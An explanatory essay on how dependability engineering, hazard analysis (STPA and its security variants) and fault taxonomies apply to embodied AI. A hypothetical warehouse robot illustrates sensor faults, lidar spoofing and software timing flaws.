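# Defining safety and reliability together for embodied AI: attacks, sensor faults and software failures

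## Embodied AI systems and the three kinds of cause behind their failures

An embodied AI system is a machine that senses its surroundings, decides with the help of a learned model, and acts physically in a continuous loop. The model learns its behaviour from data, whereas in older automation engineers write the rules by hand. Self-driving cars fit this definition, as do many drones, delivery robots and household robots. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines embodied AI by a closed loop of learned perception, reasoning and action, which excludes robots such as a factory arm that repeats a fixed path or a machine that a person steers from a distance.

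An embodied AI system can hurt people if someone attacks it, a sensor degrades, or its software is wrong. Different specialists have traditionally dealt with each cause, using their own terms and methods, and engineers disagree about whether one framework should cover all three.

### A warehouse robot as the example

The disagreement is easier to follow with an example, a wheeled robot that fetches boxes in a warehouse. It has one arm, a camera, and a lidar, which measures distance by timing the reflections of laser pulses. A worker says "bring me the blue box from shelf four". Speech recognition turns the sentence into text, and a vision-language-action model (VLA) turns the text and the camera images directly into movements of the wheels and the arm. The robot also has a safety controller, a simple, separately built part that can stop the robot whatever the VLA commands. The controller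 uses only the lidar and stops the motors when the lidar detects a person too close.

The robot is invented, but its parts are ordinary. *From Tabletop to Walking Bot* (2026) describes a VLA that drives a four-legged base and an arm. Laser scanners already guard driverless factory vehicles. The scanner maker SICK's guide, *The perfect size of the protective field on an industrial autonomous vehicle*, describes the usual arrangement, in which the vehicle slows down when a person is in the warning field and stops when a person is in the protective field. The current edition of ISO 3691-4, the safety standard for driverless industrial trucks, covers autonomous mobile robots (ISO, 2023). The previous edition already had a clause on detecting people in the path (ISO, 2020).

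### From sensing to action

Each cycle of the loop starts with the sensors. The camera provides images, the lidar provides distances, and sensors on the wheels and joints measure their positions. Each measurement describes a past moment, and that moment differs between sensors. Middleware, the software that carries messages between the robot's programs, then passes the measurements on. ROS 2 (Robot Operating System 2) is a common choice, and its delivery settings involve a trade-off. As the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory explains in *Physical AI* (2026), resending lost messages makes the data more complete but older, and a growing queue can leave a program working with outdated data.

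*VLALagBench* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design of a vision-language-action model (VLA), in which a vision-language model encodes the images and the instruction, and a second network produces a "chunk" of future movements. A chunk typically holds 10 to 50 actions, according to *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (2026), and a robot running the VLA π0 calls the model about twice a second. Between calls, the robot carries out the actions in the chunk, relying on an image that becomes more out of date with each one.

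Most VLAs run at 3 to 10 cycles a second, but industrial robot controllers need input at least 500 times a second, according to *Threading Optimization for Vision-Language-Action Model Inference in Low-Cost Smart Agricultural Manipulation* (2026). Motion control fills the gap by turning each planned movement into a rapid series of motor commands and correcting them against the measured positions. In *From Tabletop to Walking Bot*, the robot's arm receives each chunk as one trajectory, while a separate process sends commands to the base 50 times a second and sets its velocity to zero between the model's outputs. The motors then turn, the robot and its surroundings change position, and the next images record the result.

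Delay builds up at every stage, and it costs more than one might expect. Wen and colleagues ran VLAs in simulation on targets moving at 10 centimetres a second and added a delay of 100 milliseconds between image and answer. Success on one task fell from 71.5% to 40.5%. On another it fell only from 86.5% to 74.0%, so the damage depends heavily on the task. They also give a formula for the average age of the image behind an action, which holds for two of the three schedules they compared:

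average age = (H − 1)/2 + L control steps

Here H is the number of actions the robot executes from each chunk, and L is the model's computing time in steps. With ten actions of 50 milliseconds and a computing time of 100 milliseconds, the average is 6.5 steps, or about a third of a second. A warehouse robot driving at 1.5 metres a second covers about half a metre in that time. A person can also step into its path in that time, which is a good reason to have a safety controller that does not wait for the VLA.

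### Why a wrong output matters more in a machine

A reader can usually doubt or ignore a chatbot's wrong answer, but an embodied system's wrong movement command goes to a motor. Feng and colleagues point out that the same perception model can be harmless on its own and hazardous once its output drives actuators. The damage, such as a chemical spill or a crushed hand, may also be permanent. A developer can restart a simulated episode from a saved state, but *Physical AI* notes that physical systems generally have no exact and easy reset.

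The system must also get from sensing to the first motor movement within a deadline set by the physical process, so a correct estimate can arrive too late to be useful. Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* that an action can match what the user meant and still break the limits that geometry, friction and force impose, because language leaves those things out. They add that small errors can grow as they pass round the loop, with a slightly wrong position estimate leading to a slightly wrong movement and so on. That is a real risk, though feedback is meant to correct errors, and in a well-designed machine it often does.

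### One failure, three causes

Suppose the warehouse robot drives down an aisle towards a worker who is bending over a pallet with her back turned. The VLA keeps driving because its training doesn't guarantee that it will stop for people. The safety controller should stop the motors but fails to do so in time.

A dirty lidar window can cause this. Dust and grease weaken the light as it leaves and again as it returns, so the lidar misses the faint reflection from the worker's dark trousers and the scan shows an empty floor. This is a sensor fault, meaning degraded, missing or wrong sensor output that nobody intended. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, list dirt, mud and ice on the window as obstructions to a lidar's optical path. Better equipment makes this fault less likely. According to *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles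 Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021), one safety scanner can detect nearby objects even with sawdust stuck to its cover, so the example assumes a less robust lidar or a much dirtier one.

Forged lidar signals can also make the floor look empty. A lidar infers distance from returning light, so an attacker can deceive it by supplying false light. Feng and colleagues report that such forgery can invent objects, shift real ones or hide them. In the warehouse example, it hides the worker. This is an attack, a deliberate attempt to make the system misbehave, even though the attacker has not logged in to anything.

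The lidar may also be clean and free of interference while the program that passes its scans to the safety controller has a timing flaw. Suppose that whenever the processor is busy, the program passes on an earlier scan stamped with the current time. The controller then uses data that is half a second old, with no sign of the delay in the data. This is a software flaw, a mistake in design or code that is present from the start but has an effect only under certain conditions.

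An example with invented but plausible numbers shows why half a second is enough to cause a collision. The robot drives at 1.5 metres a second, needs 0.1 seconds to react, and brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared. It travels 0.15 metres while reacting and 0.75 metres while braking, so it stops within 0.9 metres, inside its protective field of 1.2 metres. With a scan that is half a second old, it travels another 0.75 metres before it reacts. It then needs 1.65 metres to stop, and hits the worker at a little over 1.1 metres a second while braking.

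Timing problems of this sort are well documented. *An Empirical Study of Interaction Bugs in ROS-based Software* (2025) traces 12 bugs to improper synchronization. *Robust sensor fusion against on-vehicle sensor staleness* (2025) shows that logs from real vehicles contain lidar or camera data that lag by one frame. *Modelling and Model-Checking a ROS2 Multi-Robot System using Timed Rebeca* (2025) derives a design rule that each action should last more than twice as long as the interval between scans, because a robot's stored map of obstacles goes out of date as the robot moves.

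The timing flaw also shows that a "separately built" safety controller can still depend on shared hardware. The controller does not rely on the VLA, but in this example it depends on a processor that other programs keep busy. *Physical AI* warns that two programs on one computer can fail together if the computer loses power or runs out of resources.

### Fault, error and failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines terms that fit attacks, sensor faults and software failures alike. A fault is the judged or supposed cause of an error. An error is a wrong state inside the system that may lead to a failure. A failure is an event in which the system's behavior departs from correct service. A fault can lie dormant for years, and it becomes active when it produces an error.

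| | Dirty lidar window | Forged lidar signals | Timing flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | Dirt that blocks laser light | False light from an attacker | Code that passes off an old scan as new |
| What makes it active | Enough dirt and a dark target | The attacker's choice of moment | A busy processor |
| Error | A scan without the worker | A scan without the worker | A scan that shows the worker farther away than she is |
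| Failure | The robot does not stop | The robot does not stop | The robot stops too late |

An outside fault usually does harm only if the system already has a weakness that lets it in. Avižienis and colleagues call this weakness a vulnerability and treat it as a fault in its own right. In the case of the forged signals, the vulnerability is that the lidar accepts false light as a genuine reflection.

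The chain also repeats from one component to the next. A lidar that delivers a scan that misses the worker has failed. For the safety controller, that failure is an external fault, which produces a new error, the stored state "path clear". The controller then fails to cut the motors, and the robot fails to stop. Whether an event counts as a fault or a failure therefore depends on where one draws the system boundary.

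The words "judged or supposed" matter too, because someone has to decide how far back to trace the cause. An investigator could name as the fault the dirt, the missing cleaning schedule, or the choice of a lidar that gives no warning when its window is dirty. Possenti and colleagues explain that under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, a fault in the strict sense is an abnormal condition that can make a part fail. Interference from the environment falls under ISO 21448, which deals with functional insufficiencies, meaning gaps in the specification or limits of performance that cause danger although nothing has broken. Possenti and colleagues still call both "faults", since both corrupt the sensor's output.

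Many errors never become failures. NASA's *Surviving an In-Flight Anomaly* describes one that nearly did, on the Mars helicopter Ingenuity's sixth flight in May 2021. The control system used motion sensors to estimate the helicopter's movement and adjusted its flight 500 times a second. A camera taking 30 pictures a second kept the estimates from drifting. About 54 seconds into the flight, one image went missing, and every later image arrived with the wrong timestamp. The software began correcting for movements that had not happened, and the helicopter pitched and rolled by more than 20 degrees. It still landed within about 5 metres of its target because the designers had left a wide margin for errors, including timing errors, and because the system stops using camera images just before touchdown.

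### Hazard, safety, reliability and security

A hazard is a system state that leads to harm in some surroundings. The warehouse robot moving at speed with a blind lidar is in a hazardous state even when the aisle is empty, though it can injure someone only when a worker is in the aisle.

Safety, in the classical sense, is the absence of unacceptable harm to people and surroundings. Reliability is the continuity of correct service, and engineers usually express it as the probability that a system will work without failure for a stated time under stated conditions. If the robot completes 99 of every 100 eight-hour shifts without a failure, its reliability over one shift is 0.99. A robot can have one of these properties without the other. One that stops for every speck of dust is safe but unreliable, and one that has delivered every box for a year may still run over a person who walks into its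 aisle.

"Correct service" is the hardest part of that definition to apply to a learned model. Avižienis and colleagues judge failure by what the system is meant to do, even where the written specification is incomplete or wrong. No specification lists the right movement for every image and spoken request, so people may recognise some of a VLA's failures only after they happen.

Security is the protection of a system against deliberate misuse or interference. Traditionally, safety engineers deal with the dirty window and the timing flaw, and security engineers deal with the forged signals, although the worker's injury is the same. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, which English separates. Feng and colleagues regard forged lidar signals as both a security incident and a safety incident.

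There are four competing approaches to this overlap. The first is to class attacks, sensor faults and software flaws together as faults. The second is to start with the hazard and work back to its possible causes. The third is to keep safety and security as separate disciplines and coordinate their work. The fourth is to create a new joint definition of safety and reliability for embodied AI. Supporters of these approaches disagree about whether one measure of risk can cover both random failures and attackers who choose when to act, whether attacks and faults have the same effects, whether the two can be told apart, and how much tests and accident records can prove about either.

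## The view that attacks, sensor faults and software flaws are all faults

The terms fault, error and failure belong to a larger scheme by Algirdas Avižienis, Jean-Claude Laprie, Brian Randell and Carl Landwehr. They put every cause of failure in one classification, including attackers, worn parts and programming mistakes, because users want a service that deserves their trust, and all of these threaten it. The worker in the warehouse aisle likewise needs the robot to stop, whatever emptied the lidar scan.

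### Dependability and security

Dependability is the ability to deliver service that people can justifiably trust. A second definition, which gives a way to judge dependability, is the ability to avoid failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. Dependability covers reliability, safety and three other attributes. Availability is readiness for correct service, so a robot that won't start lacks it. Integrity is the absence of improper alterations, and maintainability is the ability to undergo repairs and modifications.

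Security combines confidentiality, integrity and availability. In this context, the "improper" alterations that integrity excludes are unauthorised ones. Only confidentiality, the absence of unauthorised disclosure, lies outside the five attributes of dependability. Safety is not one of the three security attributes, but Avižienis, Laprie and Randell, in *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability*, call integrity a prerequisite for availability, reliability and safety. An attacker who can alter the warehouse robot's picture of the aisle has already undermined its safety.

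One practical argument for classing attacks, sensor faults and software flaws together as faults is that the same four methods apply to all of them. Engineers can prevent faults, tolerate them, remove them, or forecast how many remain and what effects they will have. Some defences work against several causes. Memory protection, for example, can stop both a program that accesses the wrong data by mistake and one planted by an intruder.

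The classification can also be used to check a dependability specification, which names the classes of fault that a system must withstand. Avižienis and colleagues count the omission of a relevant class as a fault itself. A specification for the warehouse robot that covered dust but not forged signals would therefore be faulty even if no one had attacked the robot.

### How attacks entered the scheme

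The early work was mostly about accidents. A joint committee of two engineering bodies began work on the terminology in 1980, seven position papers followed in 1982, and Laprie published a synthesis in 1985. Around the same time, some researchers tried using fault-tolerance techniques against intruders. *On Dependability Concepts with respect to Deliberately Malicious Faults* (Powell and Deswarte, 2001) describes a line of work that began with a 1985 file system. The system splits files into fragments and scatters copies across several machines, so an intruder who compromises one machine learns little, and no data is lost if one machine fails. The technique works against both intruders and broken hardware, which is good evidence that the two problems overlap.

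The 1992 book *Dependability: Basic Concepts and Terminology* formally added security as an attribute of dependability and intentional malicious faults as a class of fault. By 2004, Avižienis and colleagues saw the dependability and security communities converging. Dependability engineers had realised that accidental faults were only part of their problem, and security engineers had realised that secrecy was only part of theirs.

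Although there was agreement on concepts, Avižienis and colleagues wrote that no consensus had yet emerged on measures of dependability and security, and they listed unified measures as future work. They also reported that specialists considered some evaluations unfeasible or uninformative because no widely accepted probability theory supported them. Their examples were security against intentional faults and safety against accidental development faults, so attackers were not the only obstacle to a shared measure.

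### Eight viewpoints and 31 classes

Avižienis and colleagues classify a fault from eight viewpoints, each with two options. The table applies them to the three warehouse cases.

| Viewpoint | Options | Dirty lidar window | Forged lidar signals | Timing flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase in which it arises | Development or operation | Operation | Operation | Development |
| System boundary | Internal or external | External | External | Internal |
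| Cause | Natural or human-made | Natural | Human-made | Human-made |
| Dimension | Hardware or software | Hardware | Hardware | Software |
| Objective | Malicious or non-malicious | Does not apply | Malicious | Non-malicious |
| Intent | Deliberate or non-deliberate | Does not apply | Does not apply | Non-deliberate |
| Capability | Accidental or due to incompetence | Does not apply | Does not apply | Accidental |
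| Persistence | Permanent or transient | Permanent | Transient | Permanent |

*Threats to dependability*, a set of lecture notes on the scheme, defines a permanent fault as one that remains until somebody corrects it. Dirt that stays on the window until someone wipes it off is therefore a permanent fault.

Eight viewpoints with two options each give 256 combinations, but most of them make no sense. A natural fault such as dust has no objective, intent or professional competence, so those three viewpoints don't apply. Once a fault is classed as malicious, there is no point in also classifying it by intent or capability. External faults arise only in operation, which rules out many more combinations. Avižienis and colleagues arrive at 31 likely classes: five natural, six malicious, and twenty that people cause without malice. They expect that others may add to the list.

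The 31 classes fall into three overlapping groups. Development faults arise while people build or modify the system, physical faults affect hardware, and interaction faults come from outside the system. These groups do not separate attacks from accidents, so the dirty window and the forged signals both belong to the physical and interaction groups. The timing flaw belongs only to the development group.

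Several entries in the table are judgement calls. Forged light enters through the lidar's hardware but corrupts data. The closest precedent in the 2004 paper is physical tampering with a computer's memory, which Avižienis and colleagues class as a hardware fault. The timing flaw is non-deliberate if the programmer overlooked it, but deliberate and non-malicious if the programmer knowingly restamped old scans to save computing time. They remark that people often recognise such decisions as faults only after a failure.

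The dirty lidar window is harder to classify, because its class depends on how far back an investigator traces the cause. Dirt is natural, a missed cleaning is a human-made omission, and a poor choice of lidar is a development fault. Such choices can greatly change fault statistics. *Dependability and its Threats*, by Avižienis, Laprie and Randell, gives rough shares of failures from non-malicious faults. In ordinary computer systems, development faults account for about 60%. In larger controlled systems, such as airliners and telephone networks, they account for only 15–20%, while mistakes by people using or maintaining the system account for 40–50%. A footnote adds that analysts can often trace those mistakes back to development faults, which would move many of these failures into the development share.

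### Why an attack needs a weakness

The scheme links attacks to software flaws through vulnerabilities, which are internal faults that let external faults do harm. Powell and Deswarte explain this with two examples. In one, a cosmic ray gets through inadequate shielding on a satellite's computer and leaves a circuit stuck in one state. In the other, an attacker gets in through an account that still has its default password. The ray and the attack are external faults. The inadequate shielding and the default password are vulnerabilities that had been dormant. The stuck circuit and the intrusion are new, active internal faults, which produce the errors.

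This analysis helps engineers direct their effort, since they cannot remove cosmic rays or attackers but can add shielding and close the account. Powell and Deswarte want the diagnosis after an intrusion to cover both the attack, so that defenders can retaliate, and the vulnerability, so that they can remove it.

In the warehouse, the lidar is vulnerable because it accepts false light and doesn't warn when it is dirty. The safety controller is also vulnerable because it treats an empty scan as an empty floor. A controller that compared the lidar's readings with a radar's could detect both the dirt and the false light, at least until an attacker learned to send false signals to both sensors.

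It is less clear how strictly the rule holds. Avižienis and colleagues first call a prior vulnerability "necessary" for an external fault to cause an error, but later write that such faults "usually" need one. Dacier's *On the Resilience of the Dependability Framework* examines two attacks that are hard to reconcile with the stricter version. In the Hydraq attack of 2009, intruders entered company networks through an unpatched browser flaw. They then waited until employees had left their desks and used the employees' own access rights, which raised no alert. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, spread through four unpatched Microsoft flaws to reach industrial controllers. It then used the rights of the legitimate engineering software to reprogram the machinery and show the operators false readings.

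Both attacks needed a flaw to get in, so their first stages fit the rule. The later stages relied on permissions that worked as designed, and they fit the rule only if granting such broad permissions counts as a flaw. That is a reasonable view of Stuxnet, where a single program could both reprogram the machinery and control what the operators saw. But if anything an attacker uses counts as a vulnerability after the event, no attack could contradict the rule. The rule is therefore more useful as advice to look for a repairable weakness than as a general claim about attacks.

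### The same idea in embodied AI

Xing, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust and Secure Embodied AI*, apply a similar idea to robots and self-driving vehicles. Their survey divides vulnerabilities into three categories:

- Exogenous vulnerabilities come from outside the system. They include changing surroundings, physical tampering, deceptive inputs, network attacks and failures in dealing with people.
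- Endogenous vulnerabilities come from inside, as with failing sensors, worn mechanical parts, software bugs and design flaws.
- Inter-dimensional vulnerabilities arise where outside and inside causes combine. Examples are a network attack that exploits a software flaw, and heat or humidity that speeds up the ageing of hardware.

The first division is again between what lies inside the system and what lies outside it, so bad weather and attackers share a category. The third category has no counterpart among the 31 classes, because Avižienis and colleagues would record each combination as an external fault interacting with an internal one. A separate category is still somewhat useful to designers as a reminder to test for combinations. Xing and colleagues also use it for misunderstood instructions and poor performance in unfamiliar surroundings. This makes sense for a learned model, because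 an unfamiliar warehouse causes problems only if the robot's training hasn't prepared it well.

Avižienis and colleagues define a vulnerability as internal to the system, so an "exogenous vulnerability" would be a contradiction in their scheme. Xing and colleagues use the word for almost any source of risk, which blurs the useful distinction between a threat and the weakness that lets it affect the system.

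Their boundary is also hard to apply. They list a worker's death at a Volkswagen plant under exogenous vulnerabilities, although they attribute it to a failure in the robot's own safety protocols. They also class data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in the training data, as an attack on exogenous vulnerabilities. In the older scheme, it would be a malicious development fault and therefore internal, like a hidden function added by a dishonest programmer. The older scheme seems better here because the flaw is already in the model when the robot enters service, and no one needs to attack it again.

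### Mixed causes and identical errors

An attack that exploits a flaw counts as two faults. Avižienis and colleagues classify running an exploit, a script that uses a software weakness to break into a system, as an external, malicious fault during operation. The weakness is usually an internal development fault that somebody introduced by mistake. In the warehouse, an attacker might trigger the timing flaw by overloading the robot's processor. The robot would stop too late for the same reason as on an ordinary busy day, and one repair to the code would fix both problems. Investigators who recorded the event only as an attack might miss that repair.

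Suppose that fog drifts in through a loading door and hides the worker from the lidar. The scan looks the same as the forged one, so the errors are identical and the faults differ only in their origin. Laprie's *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems* later built this distinction into the classification by separating a fault's origin, which includes its cause and intent, from its manifestation, which includes its persistence and whether it affects hardware or software.

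The robot has to react to the fault's manifestation, because it has half a second to respond and cannot know anyone's motives. The people who respond afterwards need to know the origin, because fog requires a better sensor or a closed door, while forgery may need to be reported to the police. Even a close inspection may not reveal the origin, since dirt that someone smears on the lidar window on purpose, which is a malicious fault, can look the same as dirt that collected there naturally. Xing and colleagues note that attackers can also use bad weather to create blind spots, in which case the fault has both natural and malicious origins.

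A single classification can cover all these cases, but that doesn't mean one defence is enough for all of them. An attacker can wait until the worker bends down, whereas dust settles regardless of where she is. Avižienis and colleagues do allow for designs that assume the worst behaviour from a failed component, but these need more redundancy and can become so complex that the whole system is less dependable.

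### Faults in a learned model

Suppose the lidar is clean, nobody is attacking and the timing flaw is gone, but the VLA still steers towards the worker. Its code has no bug, its weights (the numbers it learned in training) loaded correctly, and the processor works. Engineers who inspect its many weights will find none that is wrong on its own. If nothing is broken, it seems odd to call the cause a fault.

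Research on machine learning gives this objection some support. *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (2019) describes the notion of a fault in deep learning as more complex than in traditional software. *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024) reports that the taxonomy contains 92 types of fault, drawn from 1,059 online posts and bug reports and from interviews with 20 developers. Of its lowest-level entries, 27 came only from the interviews, so written records alone are incomplete.

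*Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* identifies a fault by comparing a faulty program with its repaired version. If the repair changed the loss function, which scores the model's mistakes during training, the fault was in the loss function. This method is sensible, but it requires a repair, so it offers little help with a carefully built model that is right almost everywhere but wrong about one worker.

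*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) says that faults specific to machine learning occur in the network's structure, the learning algorithm or the training set, and that they can only increase the error rate. The link between such a fault and any one accident is therefore statistical. Having too few training images of people bending makes a collision more likely, but it may be impossible to show that this caused a particular collision. The paper argues that a different kind of failure analysis is unnecessary, because most failures of ordinary software are also wrong outputs for particular inputs.

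Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, gives the fullest reply by fitting learned models into the chain of fault, error and failure. Limits in the training data or the model's architecture create an insufficiency, a weakness that stays hidden until a certain input causes the model to produce a wrong output. A safety-related failure follows if later processing, such as a plausibility check, doesn't compensate for that output. The insufficiency corresponds to a dormant fault, and the input activates it, much as a busy processor activates the timing flaw. Road vehicle standards distinguish these insufficiencies from faults in the strict sense, but the causal steps are the same.

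A chain of this kind still needs some idea of correct service. Burton accepts that nobody can specify the right output for every input, and proposes a contract instead:

for every input i, if A(i) holds, then G(i, M(i)) must hold

Here A stands for the assumptions about the surroundings, M(i) is the system's output for input i, and G is the guarantee that the output must satisfy. For the warehouse robot, A might require normal lighting, and G might forbid any movement towards a person within two metres. No test can cover all inputs, so Burton weakens the contract to a probability:

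P(G holds, given that A holds) ≥ AC

AC, the acceptance criterion, is the lowest acceptable probability that the system keeps its guarantee. For example, if AC were 0.9999 and the model ran twice a second, it would produce 57,600 outputs in an eight-hour shift, and the system could break its guarantee an average of nearly six times per shift and still meet the criterion.

Each of those six is a failure in the ordinary sense, even though the model meets its criterion. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish a service failure, a single departure from correct service, from a dependability failure, which occurs when service failures are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. The VLA can therefore fail the worker and still be acceptable by its criterion. If that seems wrong, the criterion is flawed, which the scheme calls a specification fault. Burton shows how easily such a fault arises.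 "Detect a pedestrian in the road" is useless as a requirement until someone decides what counts as a pedestrian, how far away and how hidden the pedestrian may be, and how many misses in a row are tolerable.

Later work on AI often accepts this broad idea of a fault. *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (2024) adopts the "correct service" definition of failure and counts flawed algorithms, poor model design and bad data as faults. But the terms are not used uniformly. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) follows ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, which defines a fault as the manifestation of an error in software, whereas Avižienis and colleagues put the fault before the error. The standard also defines failure partly by "specified limits", which makes the objection harder to answer because nobody has specified limits for most of what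 a VLA does.

The reply holds by definition, but if every wrong output proves a development fault, the label adds nothing to the observation that the output was wrong. *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability* explains why the term exists: "Fault is a concept that serves to stop recursion." Without it, one could keep asking why the images were missing, why nobody noticed, and so on.

A better standard is whether correcting the supposed fault reduces failures. Engineers can add images of bending workers, retrain the VLA and measure whether it stops more often. If it does, they have good grounds for calling the missing images a fault, even if they can't prove what caused the original collision. Otherwise, they have only a hypothesis, and retraining may have introduced new weaknesses elsewhere. Research on software agents, in which a language model plans and carries out tasks, already uses links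 between faults and failures that fall short of proven causes. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) lists fault types, symptoms and root causes separately, tests for statistical associations among them, and checks the taxonomy with 145 developers.

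## The view that analysis should start from hazards, not causes

Engineers can protect the worker in the aisle without first deciding whether a VLA that steers towards her contains a fault. They can start from the state they want to prevent, a robot driving at a person it can no longer avoid, and work back to whatever could cause it. Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), developed this approach for accidents, and she and William Young extended it to attacks.

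### Accidents as a loss of control

In older accident models, one failure leads to the next, and engineers try to make each failure less likely or put barriers between them. In Leveson's model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), an accident is a loss of control, which means that the system was not kept within a required limit, such as a minimum distance between two aircraft.

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes control as a loop. A controller sends commands to a process and uses feedback to update its process model, a stored picture of what the process is doing. If that picture is wrong, the controller can send a dangerous command even when it works exactly as designed.

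One of their examples is the Mars Polar Lander. Sensors on its legs were supposed to signal touchdown so that the software could shut down the descent engines. Unfolding the legs also produced false signals, which was expected but was not in the software requirements. The software shut down the engines about 40 metres above the surface, even though no part had broken.

Avižienis and colleagues could call the missing requirement a specification fault, so both views can describe this event, but they differ on where the analyst should start. Someone who starts from component failures may never find the missing requirement. Leveson argues that a system of reliable parts can still be unsafe.

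Intent matters little at the start of a hazard-based analysis, because a false touchdown signal has the same effect whether a fault or an attacker causes it. In *Systems thinking for safety and security*, Young and Leveson (2013) argue that security analysts should pay less attention to threats and more to the system structure that lets a threat do damage. Designers can change that structure, but they have little influence over who attacks and may never learn why.

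### The stop command, step by step

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is the hazard analysis method that Leveson built on STAMP. Leveson and Thomas divide it into four steps, which the warehouse robot's stop command can illustrate.

In the first step, analysts list losses and hazards. A loss is an outcome that the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable, such as an injured worker, damaged goods or undelivered orders. Hazards are system states, as before, and analysts assume the worst surroundings. Leveson and Thomas recommend no more than seven to ten hazards, none of which should mention a component. A blind lidar is therefore a possible cause and stays off the list. Two hazards are enough here:

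- **H-1:** The robot drives towards a person who is within its stopping distance.
- **H-2:** The arm or its load comes down on a person.

Each hazard, turned round, becomes a constraint. For H-1, the robot must keep at least its stopping distance from anyone in its path.

The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram in which commands run down and feedback runs up. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) describes four typical layers in a robot controlled by a language model: a user interface, a planner, a translator that turns plans into actions, and a low-level controller. In the warehouse robot, the VLA acts as both planner and translator. The safety controller is outside this chain and can stop the motors on its own.

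The diagram shows functions and leaves out most of the hardware, so at this stage the safety controller receives "distances". Drawing the diagram can already expose gaps. Here, the safety controller gets no feedback on whether the motors have stopped.

In the third step, analysts look for unsafe control actions, which are commands that lead to a hazard in a particular situation. There are four types, and the stop command can be unsafe in all four ways.

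| Type | Example for the stop command | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided when needed | The controller sends no stop command although a person is in the robot's path, within 1.2 metres | H-1 |
| Provided when harmful | The controller cuts the motors while the arm holds a box above a worker, and the unpowered arm sinks | H-2 |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The controller sends the command more than 0.2 seconds after a person comes within 1.2 metres | H-1 |
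| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The controller releases the motors while the person is still in the path | H-1 |

The 0.2 seconds is the time the robot takes to cover the 0.3 metres between its stopping distance and the edge of its protective field. The "provided when harmful" row is a useful reminder that stopping is not always safe.

The table leaves out causes such as dirt, attackers and program code. Leveson and Thomas insist that analysts describe the actual situation first and consider errors in the controller's model of it later. For example, "The VLA commands forward movement while a person is in the path" is an unsafe control action even if no part of the VLA is defective, so analysts can address it without settling the argument about faults in learned models.

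The dirty lidar, the forged signals and the timing flaw all enter at the fourth step, in which analysts add the sensors and motors to the diagram and write loss scenarios that explain each unsafe control action:

- With the dirty lidar, the stop command is missing because dirt has emptied the scan and the process model shows a clear path.
- With the forged signals, the scenario is identical except that an attacker has emptied the scan.
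- With the timing flaw, the stop command comes too late because an old scan makes the process model place the worker farther away than she is.

Analysts also write scenarios in which the controller sends the right command but nothing happens, for instance because a relay sticks or an attacker blocks the signal. Leveson and Thomas say that to cover security, analysts need to consider only "one additional possibility" at each of these points, namely that an adversary caused the problem. The control structure and the unsafe control actions stay the same.

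Some of the resulting requirements address only one cause. For example, the lidar could timestamp each scan itself to address the timing flaw. Others, such as a speed limit, work whatever the cause. At no more than 1.2 metres a second, the robot would travel up to 0.72 metres during half a second of stale data and its 0.1-second reaction time, then up to another 0.48 metres while braking. It would stop within 1.2 metres, just short of the worker, whether the delay came from a busy processor or from someone deliberately overloading it. The lower speed would not help against an empty scan.

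### STPA-Sec, STPA-SafeSec and SAFE

STPA-Sec, Young and Leveson's security version, keeps these steps and adds intentional actions to the scenarios. It also brings security, operations and subject specialists into one team to look for vulnerable states that the system must not enter. The main change is therefore that the team considers attackers last.

Pereira, Hirata and colleagues, in *Towards combined safety and security constraints analysis*, object that STPA-Sec does not explain how safety and security teams should discover that their constraints conflict. Their example is a bank's revolving door with a metal detector. They derived 12 safety constraints with STPA and 10 security constraints with a standard American guide to security risk. Each constraint states who must or must not do what, and in which situation, so software can compare them. The software found that one constraint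 required the guard to unlock the door in an emergency and another forbade it. The solution was to block the entry lane and control the exit lane.

Such a conflict could arise in the warehouse. A security team might want the robot to reject any stop command without a valid password, but a worker with a trapped hand needs the nearest stop button to work at once.

STPA-SafeSec, by Friedberg and colleagues, adds a diagram of the components that carry out the functions. According to Pereira and colleagues, analysts check these components against a list of attacks on integrity and availability. For the warehouse robot, such a diagram would show the processor that handles the safety controller's data and also runs other programs. The timing flaw depends on this sharing, but the functional diagram shows only the word "distances".

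The SAFE method (Systematic Analysis of Faults and Errors) separates an error's immediate effect on a component from its cause. *SAFE and Secure* (Procter, Vasserman and Hatcliff, 2017) combines a model of what an adversary can do with categories of faults and errors, and requires analysts to write down assumptions that other methods leave unstated. In the warehouse, dirt and forgery both give the safety controller a scan without the worker, so analysts need to trace the consequences only once. The timing flaw has a different effect, a late scan. Laprie's separation of a fault's origin from its manifestation is similar, but SAFE builds the separation into the procedure for analysing hazards.

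### Comparisons with older methods

The two most common older methods are fault tree analysis and failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA). Like STPA, fault tree analysis starts from an unwanted event. Analysts then trace that event down to combinations of failures. In FMEA, they start from each component and trace the effects of its failures upwards. Unlike fault tree analysis, STPA also covers dangerous interactions in which nothing has failed.

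Leveson and Thomas claim that in every comparison they know of, STPA found all the causes that older methods found, and many more, at much lower cost. For details they refer readers to presentations at MIT workshops, which is thin support for such a broad claim.

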